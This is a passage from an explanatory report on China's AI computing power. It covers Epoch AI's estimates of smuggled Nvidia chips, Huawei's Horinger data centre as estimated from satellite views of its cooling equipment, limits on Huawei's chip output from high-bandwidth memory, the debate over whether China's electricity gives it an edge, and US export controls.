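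On the demand side, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch allowed for 38 to 150 sellers that year and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It raised the upper limit for April to July 2025, when the United States had effectively banned the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for export to China. One smuggler reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips in those months. Epoch also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and scaled up the total to include the rest, which gave a median of 700,000.

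Epoch combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the supply-side estimate because that estimate used documented quantities. Both distributions have long upper tails, so averaging them raises the median, which is why the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the higher estimate.

Two earlier estimates had similar chip counts but lower compute. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covered 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, extended their work to 2025.

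| Period | Estimate by | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2024–2025 | ChinaTalk | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| 2024–2025 | Epoch AI | 466,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch's compute figures are higher mainly because it assumed that smugglers moved newer chips. For 2025, it assumed that about half the chips were Nvidia Blackwells, because the Financial Times had found them widely available on the black market. An error in the CNAS method would affect all three estimates, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch used the CNAS method for the demand side of its estimate.

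Smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power but a much larger share of China's. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) compares a similar count of over 450,000 smuggled chips to one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026.

### Compute that Chinese companies use elsewhere

Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. American rules generally allow them to rent computing power from data centers abroad, subject to sanctions checks and limits on how they use it. Counts of chips in China leave out these rented chips, and Epoch's count by owner assigns them to the cloud company. Chinese developers may therefore have considerably more compute than any of the three shares suggests. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute without something like a rule requiring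 cloud companies to identify their customers.

*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports into the mainland. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so importing them would add about a third to the 1.9 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025.

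H100-equivalents also measure only rated speed. By that measure, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute in the year to April 2026, but Epoch AI cautions that the ratings may not reflect real-world performance.

### Growth of the largest sites

Epoch also tracks the largest individual sites, because a national total can consist of many small clusters, which are harder to use for one large training run. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year from 2019 to 2025. The number of chips in each system and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Hardware costs grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, and power needs doubled each year.

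The leading system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with 200,000 chips. Its hardware cost about $7 billion, and it needed about 300 megawatts of power. If past trends continued, the leading system in 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. Pilz and colleagues thought developers could probably get the chips and the money, and expected power to be the main constraint, as Epoch had in 2024.

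Since then, the record for a single site has risen faster. Epoch AI found that the record for compute had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3 times a year, while the record for power doubled every ten months, or 2.3 times a year. Compute per watt therefore grew by about 40% a year, which is slightly more than the 34% that Pilz and colleagues had measured and matches Epoch AI's separate estimate for AI hardware. More power still accounts for most of the growth. At these rates, compute would double ten times in 70 months, with seven doublings coming from more power and three from better efficiency.

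The record for AI computing power at a single site was 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, at a Google site. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have held the record at various times since. Colossus 2 in Tennessee now holds it, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. It belongs to SpaceX, which has acquired xAI.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

No Chinese site that Epoch has studied comes close. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China, and Epoch used it as a case study. Huawei does not disclose how many chips the site has, so Epoch estimated the number from the cooling equipment.

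Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, and large AI data centers need so much cooling that the equipment is visible from above. Epoch identifies the type of each cooling unit, measures its size and fans, and uses the specifications of hundreds of products to estimate how much heat it can remove. Epoch then multiplies by the number of units and subtracts the share of heat from lighting and power supplies to get the IT power, which is the power the computers can draw. It can calculate the number of chips from the IT power and the power needs of the chips the owner probably has.

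According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a Google building in Omaha, the cooling estimate almost exactly matched a permit. But estimates can be far off if Epoch misidentifies the equipment. Epoch once calculated an impossible 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

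*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes nearly identical three-story buildings in three zones at Horinger. Those in the northern zone had few cooling towers, so they probably do not house powerful AI chips. Four finished buildings in the other zones had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

Epoch then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows water vapor above a cooling tower. Others show colored ghosting around the fans, which occurs when the blades move while the satellite records the image. In March 2026, one building had a crane over it and no visible vapor, so Epoch did not count it as running. By May its fans were turning and there were cars outside, so Epoch judged it operational. By August three buildings were running.

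Epoch assumed that about 76% of the racks were in use, the rate reported for the surrounding district, which brings the three buildings to 170 megawatts. It also assumed that Huawei installs chips about four months after recording them as sold. Epoch therefore estimated that the buildings contain about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each rated at 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older 910Bs, for a total of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye checked this estimate against total sales and found it plausible that Horinger had taken 11% of all the 910Cs sold.

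The site's growth, as Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reconstructs it, has come one building at a time:

| Date | Buildings running | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 87 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 170 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 4 | 216 | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 5 | 351 | 141,000 |

In August 2026 Horinger had about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 and roughly as much as the world's largest site had two years earlier. The gap is likely to widen. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, and Horinger's projected 141,000 would be 4% of that.

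Chinese sites larger than Horinger may exist. Epoch estimates that its data center database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, and most of the compute it covers is in the United States. Cottier and Bye thought only two of the Chinese sites they reviewed, VNET's at Ulanqab and Huawei's at Wuhu, were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. But Epoch had listed Alibaba's Zhangbei site at 130,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026, well above Horinger. Epoch may have lowered that estimate since, but even 130,000 would be only 12% of Colossus 2.

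The Chinese energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab in August 2026 and says that it can produce more tokens than any other AI data center, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). But even if computers as efficient as Horinger's used all of the campus's planned 2 GW, they would provide about 950,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than Colossus 2 has now.

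The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at another site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch's projection for Horinger's fifth building implies that each of these chips has about half the computing power of an H100. DeepSeek's cluster would therefore match about 80,000 H100s, almost the same as Horinger in August 2026.

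## Why Epoch AI says chips, not electricity, hold China back

Some prominent figures in American AI think China's lead in electricity could win it the AI race. In November 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race." According to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025), he contrasted Beijing's energy subsidies with new rules that American states were considering. Later that day he softened this, saying China was "nanoseconds behind America." Paoli (2025) reports that Huang also said China had the advantage in construction and energy, and the United States in chips.

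Elon Musk told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that electricity limits AI deployment, and that companies might soon make more chips than they could turn on. Fortune (2026) noted that Chinese companies don't have this problem. Liang and Chen of DIGITIMES Asia report that Musk expected China to far surpass every other country in AI computing power, because it could soon generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States. Epoch AI also found this argument in *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series. Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* that China "isn't at all out of the game yet."

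Huang made the case most fully in April 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that because AI computations run in parallel, a country with weaker chips can link four or ten times as many of them. This uses more electricity, but that hardly matters where electricity is abundant. Huang said that China had empty data centers with the power already connected, and that Huawei had shipped millions of chips.

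Epoch AI answered the general argument in December 2025, arguing that electricity matters for AI because it runs chips, and that China has too few chips and makes weaker ones, so it would trail the United States even with unlimited power. Abundant electricity makes inefficient chips more usable, but it doesn't supply the extra chips that Huang's argument requires. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, objected that Huang was inconsistent in describing Nvidia's chips as far better while insisting that China could already make all the chips it needed. Huang also has a commercial interest, since he wants Washington to let Nvidia sell more chips to China.

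### From a closing gap to a widening one

In July 2025 Epoch still thought Chinese chips were catching up in quality. Blablová and Rahman (2025) found in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that the best Western chip was three times as fast as the best Chinese one, down from about ten times in 2018. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processor, was also improving faster in Chinese chips.

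Blablová and Rahman saw the main obstacles in manufacturing and software. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes processors for Huawei, reportedly had a yield below 50%, meaning that fewer than half of its processors worked, while TSMC's yield on comparable technology was 90%. Huawei's software for programming its chips, CANN, was unstable and poorly documented. Chinese developers had used Western hardware to train over 90% of their 130 language models in Epoch's data.

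In 2026 Epoch AI compared Huawei's plans through 2030 with Nvidia's and found that the gap between their chips was widening. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's new Ascend 950, and Epoch expected Nvidia's lead to reach about 17.5 times in 2027.

This reversal comes partly from a change of measure. The threefold gap was for 16-bit numbers and the sevenfold gap is for 4-bit numbers, which the B300 processes over five times as fast. But Huawei's Ascend 950 is also rated slower than its older 910C, at about half the speed of an H100 rather than about three quarters. Epoch attributes the drop to Huawei now depending on SMIC, whereas TSMC had made many of the 910C's processors. Larger processors are more likely to contain a defect, so Huawei probably shrank them to get more working ones from each wafer.

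Export controls keep China from getting the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits. SMIC's best process therefore fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Huawei plans to double its chips' speed in each of the next two generations, but SMIC's next process should raise transistor density by only 20%. Most of the gain would have to come from larger processors, or more of them in each package. If the plan succeeds, Huawei's Ascend 970 will approach the speed of Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, four years after the B200 arrived.

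Epoch later estimated, however, that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the target of 400,000 that Blablová and Rahman had cited. Chris McGuire had already used 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive assumption in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). He calculated that Huawei would still produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

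### Memory and Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's that of 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

The immediate limit on Huawei is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce it in quantity. Epoch based its estimate for 2026 on how much of this memory Huawei could get. The last column below is a rough calculation from the chips' rated speeds, and its total is close to Epoch's.

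| Chip | Likely source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Half of Huawei's chips therefore don't use HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts, which takes a lot of computation but less memory traffic. Generating an answer requires repeatedly reading the model's parameters from memory, so Huawei saves its HBM for chips that do this work.

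The research firm SemiAnalysis had already identified memory as the bottleneck in September 2025, in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). It calculated that SMIC could make processors for millions of Ascend chips with a modest share of its advanced capacity. It also noted that Beijing had asked Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but not those on lithography machines or Chinese access to TSMC.

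SemiAnalysis expected Chinese HBM to support 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026, close to Epoch's later figure of 240,000. But it expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips in total unless the company got more foreign HBM. Epoch's estimate is much higher, mainly because it includes 750,000 950PR chips, which use slower memory. SemiAnalysis had considered such memory unsuitable for leading models, so it is still unclear how useful these chips are in practice.

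Epoch expects Huawei's stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out in 2026, so it calculated how much computing power Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone. In this calculation, Nvidia's lead in computing power equals its advantage in usable HBM multiplied by its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of HBM.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
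| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

In 2028 Huawei would produce roughly 1 million H100-equivalents, about 1% of Nvidia's output. The memory gap shrinks because CXMT is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis expects the company to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. But Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, so Huawei will get less computing power from each gigabyte than Nvidia will. Even with as much HBM as Nvidia, Huawei would produce only a ninth as much computing power in 2028.

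The ninefold figure is uncertain because it depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in its Rubin Ultra chip. Epoch assumed 256 gigabytes, while reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. Epoch found a gap of more than 20 times across its whole range of estimates. Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth, which matters more for some work, but its output by that measure would still be only 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028.

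### The electricity these chips need

Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's Horinger data center allow an estimate of how much power all these chips would use. The site has about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power for each H100-equivalent, and a building planned for 2028 would have about 3.6. At those rates, Huawei's entire 2026 output would need roughly 2 to 3 GW, plus some more for cooling.

China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51 GW, according to a Weijin Research article that Rui Ma published in translation in *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*. Huawei's chips would use less than 1% of the capacity China added that year. Solar and wind plants produce much less than their full capacity on average, but even if China could count on only a tenth of the new capacity, it would still have more than ten times what the chips need.

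The same arithmetic shows that China is far from running out of power. If Huawei matched Nvidia's 2026 output with chips as inefficient as those at Horinger, the chips would need about 50 to 85 GW. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that China could supply 280 GW of data centers by 2030, more than double the American figure. China has recently added about 100 GW of coal capacity a year, and most of its coal plants run well under half the time.

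Rhodium allowed for the inefficiency of Chinese hardware. Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips, uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same computation. China's 280 GW would therefore support as much computation as about 110 GW of data centers with Nvidia chips. Rhodium concluded that this would be enough to match American computing power in 2030, if China could get the chips.

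On Rhodium's scale from 0 to 4, China scores 1.6 for energy and the United States scores 0.6. For semiconductors, China scores 0.6 and the United States 0.7, while America's partners together score 2.5. The American advantage in chips therefore depends heavily on companies in places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

Weijin Research says the United States lacks power, while China has plenty but uses it inefficiently for computation. Weijin calculated that CloudMatrix uses 130% more electricity per operation than Nvidia's system. Subsidized data centers in China pay about 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour and American industry about 9.1 cents, so the electricity for each operation costs roughly 40% more in China. But if chips cost ten times as much as power, as Epoch estimated for the newest data centers, the extra electricity would add only about 4% to the combined bill. Inefficiency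 is therefore a much smaller problem for China than the chip shortage, at least at home. Rhodium expects it to matter more for Chinese companies trying to sell AI systems in countries with less power to spare.

### Linking many weaker chips

*Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, an essay on Huawei's strategy, defends Huang's view by comparing whole systems instead of single chips. CloudMatrix delivers about 300 petaflops (3e17 operations a second), while Nvidia's GB200 system delivers 180. CloudMatrix also draws 559 kilowatts to the Nvidia system's 145, but China has enough electricity to supply it. The essay argues that Chinese companies are better off with a less efficient system they can reliably buy than a better one Washington may block, and that using it will help Huawei improve it.

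Epoch AI agrees that Huawei is most competitive in large systems. Huawei planned to ship one with 8,192 chips in late 2026, while Nvidia's standard system links 72. But Huawei's network cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection at that scale, so performance will depend on how well software confines heavy traffic to neighboring chips. Huawei has not published the measurements that outsiders would need to judge this.

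Better networks would help Huawei get more out of each chip but would not increase its chip supply. CloudMatrix needs more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's system to do 1.7 times the work, so it uses up chips, which are already scarce in China. McGuire calculated that even under his most aggressive assumptions, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable systems.

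Huang has a better argument when he says that China already has enough computing power to train advanced models. By the method of Epoch's 2024 report, 880,000 H100-equivalents running for six months at 40% of peak speed would perform about 1.1e28 FLOP, roughly 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4. But no developer could use all of Huawei's chips, and half of them lack the memory bandwidth that training needs. Software is also a problem. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

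Chinese developers themselves complain about a lack of computing power. Goujon and colleagues report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that the largest American models used 800 billion parameters at a time, while Chinese developers were limited to tens of billions. He reportedly blamed the shortage of compute, which also gives researchers fewer chances to experiment.

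### How long export controls can hold China back

Export controls limit both the number and the quality of Huawei's chips, but stockpiles and evasion delayed their effect. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend processors that reached Huawei in violation of the rules. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the HBM controls. Huawei's output in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what it can make from Chinese parts.

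CFR's McGuire agrees that chips are China's constraint and warns that Washington could relieve it. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. McGuire calculated that exports of 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch's numbers support this, since 3 million H200s are equivalent to about 3 million H100s, more than three times Huawei's output for 2026. China could easily power them, because they would need only about 5 GW at Epoch's 2024 figure of 1.7 kilowatts per chip.

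Sales on that scale also require Beijing's consent, and Beijing has held up large imports of H200s, which seems odd for a country short of chips. McGuire had said that an earlier refusal to import Nvidia chips was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. Beijing may also want to protect Huawei's market. SemiAnalysis believes that China's leaders want their own supply at every stage of the industry.

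Washington could also tighten the controls. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would press allies to stop servicing advanced chipmaking machines already in China. Goujon and colleagues expect that the machines could gradually fail without this maintenance. But China could retaliate by restricting exports of minerals and magnets that the machines' makers need.

Whether China's electricity supply eventually gives it the lead depends on when advanced AI arrives. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project forecasters behind the "AI 2027" scenario, argues that energy matters only once a country has chips to run, and that China could not make enough by 2027 or 2028, when the forecasters expected AI to start rapidly improving itself. If that happened in the 2030s instead, they thought China would be in a strong position. They expected China to make large numbers of its own chips in the early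 2030s if the United States kept enforcing its export controls poorly, and perhaps not until the late 2030s if it enforced them well.

In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China has 18 times as much capacity for making HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028. At the rates for Horinger, those chips would need about 25 to 65 GW. American companies might wait years to connect that much load to the grid, whereas China would probably have the power ready.
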